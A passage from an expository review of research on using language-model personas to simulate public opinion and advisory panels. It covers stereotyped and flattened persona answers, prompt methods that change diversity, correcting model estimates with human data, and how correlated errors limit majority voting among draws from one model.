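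The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For every answer from a model, they found the closest answer by a member and the closest by an outsider, and tested which was nearer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity, for 24 results per identity across the four models. On the question of what life is like for the group in America, the persona's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 results for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people.

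On political questions, the effect appeared in only 15 of 48 results for white people, but in more than half for people with impaired vision and nonbinary people. It largely disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword a complaint positively. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the training text, because people rarely state their identity when they write about immigration or healthcare, so text that names a group is often by someone outside it. When prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see images of the crowds at the border.

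The same study measured flattening within groups. For each identity and question, Wang and colleagues checked how far apart 100 answers were in meaning, how many unusual words and phrases they contained, and how many points of a five-point scale they covered. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real group members. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points.

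Wang and colleagues blame the models' overly uniform answers on the training objective, which they say rewards models for producing the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful as it stands, because a model predicts text best when it gives every possible continuation its true probability, including the uncommon ones. Post-training may be part of the cause, but one of the four models was trained on data with moralising answers removed, and its answers were also too uniform.

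### What this does to a panel of types

If the official asks one model to advise on kidney payments as a conservative, a socialist and a nun, she gets the model's idea of each, and the three are likely to disagree more neatly than real people would. In the invented survey, if the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen low-paid worker favours payment more than a randomly chosen professional does about 41% of the time. In the simulation, this happens in about one in 5,000 pairs. If she relied on the simulation, she would think that payment sets workers against professionals, when most of the disagreement is within each group.

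The panel would also leave out dissenters, such as socialists who favour payment. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared Korean survey respondents with personas of the same sex, age, education and region. Two such personas chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. The personas' answers could also misrepresent which groups held which view. On a divisive environmental question, 32% of personas aged 60 and over supported one option, the lowest share of any group. Among real people of that age, 53% supported it, a higher share than among those aged 19 to 29.

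Asking the same panel about more issues might not reveal much either. In Bang and colleagues' surveys, simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. A simulated conservative is more likely than a real one to hold the whole set of conservative opinions. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and only the politically engaged tend to hold a consistent set.

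The official could try combining identities, for example by asking for a Catholic conservative. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models use both parts of such a description. They first measured the errors a model makes with each identity alone. If the model uses both, its errors for the combination should resemble the two sets of errors added together. In 75 to 81% of cases across eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the errors looked more like those for a single identity. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%. Allowing for chance, it would have been about 40% if the model combined the identities perfectly and about 84% if it always dropped one, so the model came close to ignoring one identity. Among real Americans, the effects of two identities roughly add up.

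### Stereotypes as a source of arguments

The official might reply that she wants to know the arguments for and against paying donors, not how many people hold each view. A stereotypical socialist may state the case against markets in organs more clearly than a real one with mixed feelings. Exaggeration could even help, because personas whose views differ more might raise a wider range of considerations.

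Wang and colleagues asked the models three brainstorming questions, such as what harms might come from an app that lets people rent other people's personalities. Some prompts defined a persona by race, gender, age group or disability. Others used a political leaning, a star sign, a Myers-Briggs personality type or a random description that included details such as a pet's name and a favourite meal. For each kind of prompt, they collected 99 answers and measured how much the answers varied in meaning.

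Prompts with no persona generally produced the least variety, which supports using roles to lengthen a list of arguments. But demographic identities weren't necessary for the greatest variety on any model. Random descriptions usually produced the most, partly because the answers repeated details from them. Star signs and personality types also worked well on one model. A star sign gives almost no information about a person's opinions, so varied answers aren't evidence that a model accurately represents what different groups think.

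Wang and colleagues also object that demographic prompts essentialise identity, meaning they treat it as a fixed, innate trait that determines how people think. A prompt that asks for the view of "a Black woman" assumes that being a Black woman should make the answer different. GPT-4 sometimes opened its answers in that role with "Hey girl!" and its answers as a white man with "Hey buddy". If other prompts produce as much variety, an official who only wants a longer list has little reason to use demographic ones.

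Arguments that vary in meaning may still be bad. The official can judge that herself, but she can't so easily notice what is missing. When Wang and colleagues asked what life is like for nonbinary people, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Real participants brought up complications that the models missed, such as disputes over who counts as nonbinary and some nonbinary people's use of "he" as well as "they". A simulated low-paid worker may likewise give the official a sound argument about exploitation but omit what low-paid workers themselves would want her to consider.

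## What richer personas and other prompts recover

Most of the simulated groups described so far came from short demographic profiles, and better prompts may produce better advisers. A prompt can widen the range of opinions a panel expresses or bring those opinions closer to what real people think, but few methods do both. The official needs a wide range when she is looking for arguments she has missed, and realistic opinions when she wants to know how many low-paid workers would welcome payment for kidneys.

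### One sentence about a job

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, compared the common ways of getting varied opinions out of one model. The experiment used seven models from seven companies and 100 open-ended questions that people had really put to a chatbot, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Yao wrote 20 personas and described each of them at four lengths:

1. An occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher."
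2. The occupation plus a name, age, race, gender and home town. The teacher becomes Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta.
3. All of this plus education, income, marital status, religion and politics, about 60 words in total.
4. All of this plus a life story of about 150 words.

In a fifth condition, the model had no persona. Yao also varied how the model answered. It answered once, answered and then received the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?" twice, or played five personas who discussed the question over three rounds.

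To measure diversity, Yao had another model split every answer into single opinions, meaning statements that someone could agree or disagree with. An embedding model then turned each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The main measure is mean pairwise distance, the average distance between all pairs of opinions. For N opinions with embeddings x₁ to x_N,

MPD = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j,

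where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Three opinions with distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 between them have an MPD of 0.6. Because it is an average, a longer answer doesn't score higher just for containing more opinions.

The table gives the average MPD for six of the models. It omits GPT-5.4-mini, which Yao did not run in every condition.

| Persona | One answer | Follow-up questions | Group discussion |
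|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Occupation | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Plus name, age, race, gender, place | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Plus education, income, religion, politics | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Plus life story | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

When each persona answered once, the occupation alone gave about 80% of the gain from the full life story, averaged over all seven models. The share was about half on Llama 4 Maverick, and on GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5 the occupation did better than the life story.

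Adding a name, age, race, gender and place to the occupation reduced diversity on Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini. Human judges compared 42 pairs of answers and called the occupation-only answer broader in 38.1% of judgments and the more detailed persona's answer broader in 28.6%, though that gap could be due to chance. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of associations, while demographic details call up stereotypes or push the model to stay consistent with them. However, the occupation prompts ended with "Respond from that perspective", and Yao's example of a more detailed persona prompt lacks that instruction, which could explain part of the drop.

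Yao found negligible effects from raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, or mentioning that respondents vary in age, race and income. An official who can't change the temperature on her model therefore loses little, and as noted earlier, higher temperatures also make each persona less consistent. Assigning one of five personality descriptions, such as "direct, pragmatic, and focused on efficiency", did more, producing about 37% of the gain from assigning an occupation.

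Adding personas helped more than lengthening their descriptions. When Yao split 20 personas into four groups of five, 59 to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some of this difference is due to chance. When the same model answered without a persona, about 29% of the kinds of opinion had no close match between two random halves of its answers, and smaller samples would match less often.

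### Different procedures reach different opinions

Follow-up questions and group discussion both produced more varied opinions than a single answer did, and neither was clearly better on MPD. But on average, 79% of the kinds of opinion from one procedure had no close match in the other. Yao subtracts the 29% expected by chance, concludes that about half were really absent from the other procedure, and recommends running both and merging the results. The true figure may be lower, because the chance rate comes from one model answering without personas, whose opinions were more alike to begin with. A second run of the same group discussion might also have produced many unmatched opinions.

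The effect of the personas also depended on the procedure. After adjusting for the number of opinions, the full personas produced 82% more kinds of opinion than no persona when the model received follow-up questions, but only 15% more in group discussion, where each persona could read what the others had written.

### Spread without disagreement

Mean pairwise distance measures how far apart opinions are in meaning, and it can be high even when nobody holds those opinions. Yao acknowledges that it could reward off-topic or implausible answers and does not show whether a view is as common on the panel as among people.

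The distance in meaning between answers can also rise without any disagreement. Suppose the official's surgeon opposes paying kidney donors because the operation can go wrong, and her economist opposes it because payment may drive away unpaid donors. Their opinions are far apart in meaning, but both oppose payment. Giving a persona an occupation may work so well partly because it changes what the answer is about. That helps an official who wants a longer list of considerations, but she still won't know whether anyone on the panel supports payment.

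### Names and interviews

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) kept the demographic group constant and changed how the prompt conveyed it. They described the group with an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"), labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They either told the model it was that person, asked it to think of such a person, or presented the details as an interview in which the person had just stated their race and gender. They tested all nine combinations on five open models.

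When the personas described themselves, prompts that used names or interviews produced fewer of the words that set a group apart from white people or men, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most others. Interviews also stopped OLMo-2-32B from switching languages. When Lutz and colleagues asked it in English to think of someone explicitly labelled Hispanic, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none in the interview format.

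On most of the models, names and interviews also made the self-descriptions within a group more varied. For names, some of this variety came from the researchers, who used ten surnames per group but gave all of a group's other personas the same description. A name also conveys less about identity than a label does, so fewer stereotyped words could mean that the identity is partly missing from the output. The models sometimes misinterpreted the name, as when surnames common among Black Americans produced residents of France, including a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris.

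Survey questions are a better test of accuracy because real groups differ in their answers. Lutz and colleagues measured how far each simulated group's answers were from the real group's. On OLMo-2-7B, their best model, the average distance was 0.14 for most prompts, including interviews that used names, and 0.12 for interviews that stated race and gender explicitly. Random answers scored 0.25. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse on average than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999, often choosing the majority's answer and giving the others almost no probability.

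### Choosing what the profile says

Adding more detail to a persona doesn't reliably help, but adding relevant detail might. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it does. In one study it cites, irrelevant details such as a favourite colour reduced accuracy on factual labelling tasks by up to 30 percentage points. In another, a person's three past opinions closest in subject to the question worked as well as their demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined. To predict a worker's view of kidney payments, the official would do better to specify what the worker thinks about paying blood donors than to add a home town and a hobby.

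Fröhling and colleagues propose choosing the persona's details separately for each question, either from correlations in survey data or by asking the model which details would be useful. They expect personas to help most where people disagree. Where nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer probably already matches the majority's, and a persona can only move it away from that answer. In earlier work on labelling texts, however, personas worked better where human judgments were fairly consistent.

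Another approach is to infer the profile from what someone has done. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. The model wrote a persona for each person and guessed their demographics. For each demographic group, the researchers then used 30 matching personas to estimate how people would answer new questions.

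Lee and colleagues scored the averaged estimates by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real group's. On the General Social Survey, the share was 16.3% for personas based on shopping and 16.9% for those based on film reviews. A prompt stating just one attribute, such as "You are Male", did better at 15.1%, while a prompt with no information about the group scored 16.9%. Across five surveys, personas built from unrelated data rarely beat the one-attribute prompt.

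Much of the problem was that personas were assigned to the wrong demographic groups. When Lee and colleagues assigned personas using people's true demographics, the match improved substantially. Personas inferred from some of a person's answers to the target survey did best on its remaining questions, especially for small groups, and improved as more answers became available. The eleven models in *Necessary for What?* made little use of eight earlier answers pasted into the prompt, so turning the answers into a description of the person, or supplying more of them, may make a difference.

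### Giving each persona its own opinions

The remedy that Bang and colleagues propose, as mentioned earlier, is to give each persona fixed characteristics of its own. They draw three at random for each persona:

1. How closely it follows politics.
2. How important it considers each of six values, including tradition, security and benevolence.
3. On which issues it is more liberal or more conservative than most people who share its general politics. Personas that follow politics closely have no such deviations, and those that barely follow it have many.

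They then sharpen the model's probabilities and adjust the results to party totals, two steps described earlier.

They compared the new personas with demographic profiles, invented life stories and other prompts by measuring how far the correlations between simulated opinions were from those between real people's opinions. A method can lower this error by answering at random, so they compared methods at the same reliability, 90% of the human level. With Qwen, on the survey with a ten-day retest, the error was 1.65 for the new personas and 2.15 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The new personas had the lowest error on all three surveys with both open models. Prompts padded with hobbies and daily routines had an error of 2.10, so the length of the description doesn't explain the gain.

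This is the strongest result for prompting that uses no individual's answers, although it relies on totals from a human survey. The disagreements come largely from the random draws. On Qwen, Bang and colleagues got most of the improvement (an error of 1.74) by applying the same draws directly to the demographic personas' answers, without telling the model about the draws. On Gemma, this method gave an error of 2.46, compared with 1.70 when the model received the characteristics in words, so Gemma contributed by turning those characteristics into coherent opinions.

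On GPT-6.1-Sol, the new personas beat the alternatives when Bang and colleagues adjusted answers to national totals (2.47 against 3.91), but not when they adjusted them to totals by party (2.22 against 1.91). Simulated people were still too easy to sway. A news story on crime, terrorism, health care or the economy moved real people's views on related spending by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. It moved Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64 and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

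### Personas chosen to be far apart

A small panel of advisers can be chosen to represent the public or to differ as much as possible. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for each, picking a few personas from a large pool using distances between the embeddings of their descriptions. Coverage picks personas so that 90% of the pool lies within the smallest possible distance of at least one of them. Dispersion maximizes the distance between the two most similar picks.

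The two procedures select very different sets. At a distance where the coverage set represented 90.1% of the pool, the dispersion set represented 0.5%. Most personas are clustered in the middle, so a representative set comes mainly from there, while dispersion selects personas from the edges. A third procedure used a model to write new, stranger personas before applying dispersion, and the resulting set represented 0.2% of the original pool.

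The unrepresentative sets produced the wider range of ideas. When Moon and colleagues switched from coverage to dispersion in six otherwise identical set-ups on two tasks, the answers became more varied in all 12 comparisons. Across all the persona sets they tried, persona variety was more loosely related to answer variety, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.55.

They also had Gemma-4-31B list unusual uses for objects such as a tin can. On their measure of the spread of ideas, the model scored 1.42 with no persona, 1.54 with random personas and 2.53 with the newly written ones. Usefulness fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08. On a task that asks for ten unrelated nouns, random personas made almost no difference.

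On the tin-can task, a prompt written to elicit creativity produced a spread of about 5.2 without any personas, twice what the best personas achieved alone. Adding those personas raised the spread to 6.11. The creativity prompt had already lowered usefulness from the plain prompt's 4.30 to about 3.4, and the personas did not lower it further. Instructions can therefore help, even though Yao's short request for diverse perspectives did not. But brainstorming about tin cans is very different from giving moral advice, where a suggestion may be unusual because it is bad.

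The pool consisted of written persona descriptions, so even the coverage set represented those descriptions and not a real public. But the official still faces the same tension, because a panel of a monk, a libertarian and a former organ broker might raise more considerations than five typical citizens, yet she would learn almost nothing from it about what the public thinks.

### Asking for several answers at once

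The official could also ask the model for several views before it settles on one. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 100 respondents to the World Values Survey. They had three models generate five claims for each part of a person's profile, such as sex or education. The model then summarised where the claims agreed and conflicted, and answered as the person.

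The answers were more varied than with a plain persona prompt, and in five of nine comparisons they were closer to the human distribution. But the models still picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. For half the questions, their claims all took the same side whatever the profile. For example, the models always produced claims in favour of allowing governments to keep people under video surveillance in public. Where the claims did conflict, the final answer often did not reflect the conflict. One simulated man born in the 1970s disagreed that boys benefit more from university, although one of the claims said they do and the real man had agreed.

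Verbalized sampling is a simpler version of the same idea. The model lists several answers in one reply and gives a probability for each. The user can read the list or draw from it according to those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, reported that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. The probabilities are the model's own estimates, and they may not match how often people give each answer. Lee and colleagues used a related format for surveys, asking each persona for a percentage for every option. With one attribute in the prompt, 13 to 32% of answers, depending on the survey, would still have had to change to match the real group's.

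### Adding what real people said

The most accurate simulations of individuals use data from those individuals. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a model answer surveys as each person, with that person's transcript in its prompt. The model matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would get about 68% right.

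According to Fröhling and colleagues, Park's team also found that ordinary survey answers from the same people worked about as well as interviews, while accuracy fell significantly when the model was given only age, gender, race and ideology. Fröhling and colleagues cite a 2026 test of digital twins (simulations of particular people) in which adding attributes made the answers more realistic. Yao's longer personas added little variety, but Yao invented them, and invented details lack the information about a person's opinions that real ones carry.

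Fine-tuning puts the human data into the weights instead of the prompt. Researchers train the model on survey results until the probability it gives each option comes closer to the share of people who chose it. Bang and colleagues credit this with making simulations more faithful, but they cite a study in which fine-tuned models still failed to reproduce how opinions correlate in the World Values Survey. In another study they cite, simulated philosophers held views that fit together too neatly, and further training only partly helped. The views of the official's Kantian and utilitarian personas may also be too neat.

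The added diversity in these methods comes from the people who gave the interviews or answered the surveys. The language model extends their answers to new questions, though it isn't always needed for this. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a statistical model fitted to human answers matched the best simulated respondents without using a language model.

With less data, the official can correct the model's averages. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, build on a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

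corrected average = average of the model's answers for everyone + average of (human answer − model's answer) for the people actually asked.

In the invented kidney survey, the model put low-paid workers' average support at 2.0. If the official asked 50 of them and their answers averaged 0.8 above the model's predictions for the same 50, she would correct the figure to 2.8. A better model would make the result more precise, but the correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as she chooses the 50 at random or adjusts for how she chose them.

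Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, since people of different ages disagree about them. For each age group, they calculated a range that should have contained the group's true average about 90% of the time. With GPT-5.2 and persona prompts alone, the range contained the true average 13.3% of the time. The human correction raised this to 95% and reduced the average error from more than 19 percentage points to 3.9.

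They also tried sending more human raters to the groups for which the model seemed least accurate. This reduced the error for people aged 50 and over from 5.6 points to 5.2, but the average error across all age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Someone who cares most about one badly simulated group might accept the higher average error.

The official would learn from a corrected average that low-paid workers are less opposed to payment than the model's output had indicated, but she would not learn their arguments. For those, she would have to ask the 50 workers.

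## How many independent judgments a panel of one model gives

The official also wants her panel to catch mistakes, which it can do only if its members err on different questions. Researchers have measured how often panel members drawn from a single model err on different questions.

### The jury theorem and its condition

Condorcet's jury theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns k voters who each answer a two-option question correctly with probability p. If k is odd and the votes are independent, the majority is right with probability

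P(k) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of k. If p is 0.7, one voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, of five 84%, of eleven 92% and of twenty-one 97%. If p is below one half, more voters make things worse. Five voters who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 16% of the time.

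Votes are independent if learning that one voter is wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) finds a high correlation between repeated draws from one model. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) treats this correlation as zero because the draws seem fully independent, since each starts from the same prompt and the random choices in one have no effect on the next.

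The two papers can both be right. Draws are independent on any single question, but across a set of questions their errors go together, because the model is good at some questions and bad at others. If pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly and p̄ is the average of these chances, the error correlation between two draws is

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

For a model with 70% accuracy, ρ is 0 if it is right 70% of the time on every question, in which case voting works as Condorcet described, and 1 if it always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, in which case voting changes nothing. Most models are somewhere in between. A model that is right in 80% of draws on 80 questions and in 30% of draws on another 20 has an average accuracy of 70% and a ρ of about 0.19. A vote of five draws gets about 79 of the 100 questions right. A vote of a million gets 80, because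 most draws are wrong on the other 20.

### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes expresses this overlap as a panel size. If each of k votes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview people in clusters, since neighbours tend to give similar answers. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

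| Error correlation ρ | Effective votes from 5 | Effective votes from 30 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between advisers is 0.4, the official gains about half an independent judgment by asking thirty of them instead of five. Advisers after the first add almost nothing if the correlation is 0.8.

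The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't directly determine how accurate a majority vote is. Sasahara and colleagues give a counterexample with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none are right on 20%. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them equivalent to about 1.5 independent advisers. Yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent advisers with the same individual accuracy. A majority's accuracy depends on how errors are distributed across the whole panel, which the correlation between pairs only partly determines.

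### A bias that every member shares

Some of the official's questions call for a number. If she averages k estimates, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k,

where b is the bias that all the advisers share, σ² is the variance of their estimates around it, and ρ is the correlation between those deviations. The second term shrinks as k grows, until it reaches σ²ρ. The first term does not contain k, so it never shrinks.

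Suppose payment would raise the number of transplants by 10%, but the model's answers average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single question the draws are independent, so ρ is 0. One answer has an expected squared error of 20² + 10² = 500, so its typical error is √500, or 22.4 points. Averaging five answers reduces the typical error to 20.5 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 20.0. The average also becomes very stable, and the official could easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

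Fortuna and Bertalanič measured bias and variance on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities people don't know offhand. They measured error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the answer was off by a factor of 10. Across ten small open models, the typical bias on a problem was about 2, a factor of 100, while repeated answers from one model had a standard deviation of about 0.75. Bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging even an unlimited number of answers from one model could have removed only about 13% of it. On a slightly different measure, averaging five answers reduced the error by 6% and averaging thirty by 7%.

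Some of the bias came from wrong answer keys. When Fortuna and Bertalanič dropped the 144 problems on which the models' median estimate differed from the key by more than a factor of a thousand, the share due to bias fell only to 82%. This probably also removed some problems on which the key was right and the models were all badly wrong, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

### What the official can infer from a vote

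If five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right with probability

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 98.6%.

If the five are copies that always give the same answer, their agreement adds no information and they are right 70% of the time. The official sees the same five votes in both cases.

Partial overlap makes unanimous answers less reliable than one might expect. Suppose the five advisers give identical answers, as copies would, on 40% of questions and answer independently on the rest, which gives an error correlation of 0.4. They would then be unanimous on about half of all questions, and right on only 76% of those.

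When independent advisers with the same accuracy p disagree, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin, because each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other. With a margin of m votes, that probability is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ). At 70% accuracy, a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time. A 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority of fourteen such advisers is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6. Users therefore have good reason to trust a narrow majority less.

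How often a panel splits can show whether its members' votes are dependent, but not whether its majority is right. A panel drawn from a model that is right in 30% of draws on a question splits exactly as often as one drawn from a model that is right in 70%. Sasahara and colleagues simulated fourteen advisers, each with 70% accuracy. They found at least two votes on each side in 95% of cases when the advisers were independent, but in only 63% when they shared a strong common influence. That influence also raised the chance that all fourteen were wrong from about one in twenty million to one in 66.

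The official could compare how often her panel splits with how often independent advisers would. She would first need to estimate the advisers' accuracy, using questions whose answers she knows. She would also have to allow for easy questions, because advisers agree on those whether or not they are independent.

### Slips and settled mistakes

Asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer is called self-consistency. It removes errors that the model makes in a minority of its answers. If the model usually adds up the cost of a payment scheme correctly but sometimes drops a digit, a vote will very likely give the right total. Voting doesn't remove errors that the model makes in most of its answers. If the model learned an outdated figure for the cost of dialysis, the vote will keep giving that figure.

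Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compared self-consistency with a single reasoned answer from small open models. Voting raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 48.6% to 53.2%. It added 6.6 percentage points on school mathematics, where a single answer was right 74% of the time. On competition problems, where a single answer was right less than 12% of the time, it added 0.8 points, since voting can't help much when the right answer is rarely the most common one.

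Fortuna and Bertalanič found much smaller gains with 13 open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Going from two draws to thirty raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. The average error correlation between draws was 0.78, which limits a panel of any size to about 1.3 effective votes.

Much of the difference probably comes from whether the models reasoned before they answered. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, so most models had no chance to work through the problem first. Two models reasoned before answering anyway. Their error correlation was lower, at 0.66, and going from one draw to thirty improved their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, compared with changes of between −1.0 and +1.0 for the others. A model that writes out several steps can make a mistake at a different step each time, and voting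 removes errors that vary in this way. An official who uses self-consistency should therefore let the model reason before it answers.

Making the draws more varied does not necessarily help. Fortuna and Bertalanič used a fairly low temperature of 0.4, but when they raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 on one model, voting accuracy stayed the same even though the error correlation fell. The extra variety consisted largely of different wrong answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna saw something similar in another set of draws, which required a number instead of a choice from a list. The answers kept getting more varied as the number of draws grew, but their correctness remained so strongly correlated that the effective number of votes still leveled off.

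Sometimes the right answer appears in the draws but loses the vote. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the models got at least one right answer in thirty draws on 54% of school mathematics problems, compared with 34% for a single draw. Yang and colleagues try to recover such answers by comparing reasons instead of counting votes. Their system finds the step where two lines of reasoning diverge and asks a model which continuation is better supported. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the system chose the right answer on 65% of school mathematics problems and 82% of competition problems. The official can make the same comparison herself by reading the dissenting answer before rejecting it.

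### People who guess twice

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people under the name "the crowd within". In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But a second guess made immediately helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

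Waiting between guesses probably helps people because they forget the first guess and draw on different memories for the next. A model gains nothing from a delay, since a new conversation already starts without the first answer. The remaining overlap between its answers comes from its weights.

In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more than it did for people who had simply guessed again. Persona prompts might help a model in a similar way, by leading it to different considerations and so to different errors.

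### Thirty-one readers of the same stories

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, measured how far persona prompts lead a panel's members to make different errors. For each question, a persona read three short stories and decided which of two was more like the third. Eighteen personas were specialists, such as a psychoanalyst, a postcolonial critic and a fact checker. The other thirteen were lay people, including a taxi driver, a nurse and a sixteenth-century pirate. Three open models played all 31 roles on 200 development questions, ten times over.

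Errors had an average correlation of 0.388 between pairs of specialist personas and 0.461 between pairs of lay personas. By the formula, 18 specialist personas are worth about 2.4 independent votes and 13 lay personas about 2.0. But these correlations do not describe a panel of one model, because Upravitelev and colleagues first combined each persona's votes from all three models. They also report the correlations within each model. The table gives these along with the effective numbers of votes, which they did not calculate.

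| Model playing the roles | Error correlation, specialists | Effective votes from 18 | Error correlation, lay people | Effective votes from 13 | Accuracy of all 31 by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 2.2 | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.21 | 3.9 | 0.24 | 3.4 | 60.8% |
| All three combined | 0.39 | 2.4 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 75.8% |

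Gpt-oss-20b had the most effective votes and by far the worst result. Its personas were right only about 57% of the time, and their answers often changed between runs. Over ten runs, a persona gave its most common answer 72% of the time, compared with 92% on Gemma and about 62% expected from coin tosses. Random answers have uncorrelated errors, so a low correlation helps only if the individual votes are reasonably accurate.

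Voting raised accuracy over the average persona from about 69% to 74.3% on Qwen, but by only about 2.5 points on Gemma, where the personas agreed more. Every vote came from a persona, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain was due to the roles and how much to asking 31 times. Separating the two would require comparing the panel with 31 draws from the same model without any role.

The specialists were individually slightly less accurate than the lay people, but their combined vote was slightly more accurate, at 76.0% against 75.3%. Upravitelev and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' errors being less correlated. The explanation is reasonable, but the difference is between one and two questions out of 200, and on Gemma the lay people's combined vote was more accurate.

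Choosing the best roles in advance did not work either. The most accurate combination of eight voters the researchers found scored 82.0% on the development questions. On 400 new questions it scored 70.5%, almost the same as the 70.25% from a simple vote of all the voters. An official who picked her panel using a short record of past questions would face the same risk.

At least one of the 31 personas was right on 97.2% of questions on Gemma, 99.1% on Qwen and 99.8% on gpt-oss. These figures mean little because each question had two options, so whenever the personas disagreed, at least one had to be right. They measure only how rarely the whole panel was wrong together, and gpt-oss, the least accurate model, had the highest figure. If two of the official's advisers disagree about whether payment would drive away unpaid donors, one must be right, but she still has to work out which.

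Some answers scored as errors may have been valid. The feminist literary critic had the lowest accuracy, at 63.6%, and personas of every kind tended to do worse when they used words such as "gender roles". Upravitelev and colleagues suggest either that these themes distracted the model from what the test measured, or that they led to valid readings that were scored as wrong. The people who made the answer key often disagreed with one another. Error correlation is a better guide for the official's factual questions than for moral ones, which may have no answer key.

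### Expert roles and accuracy

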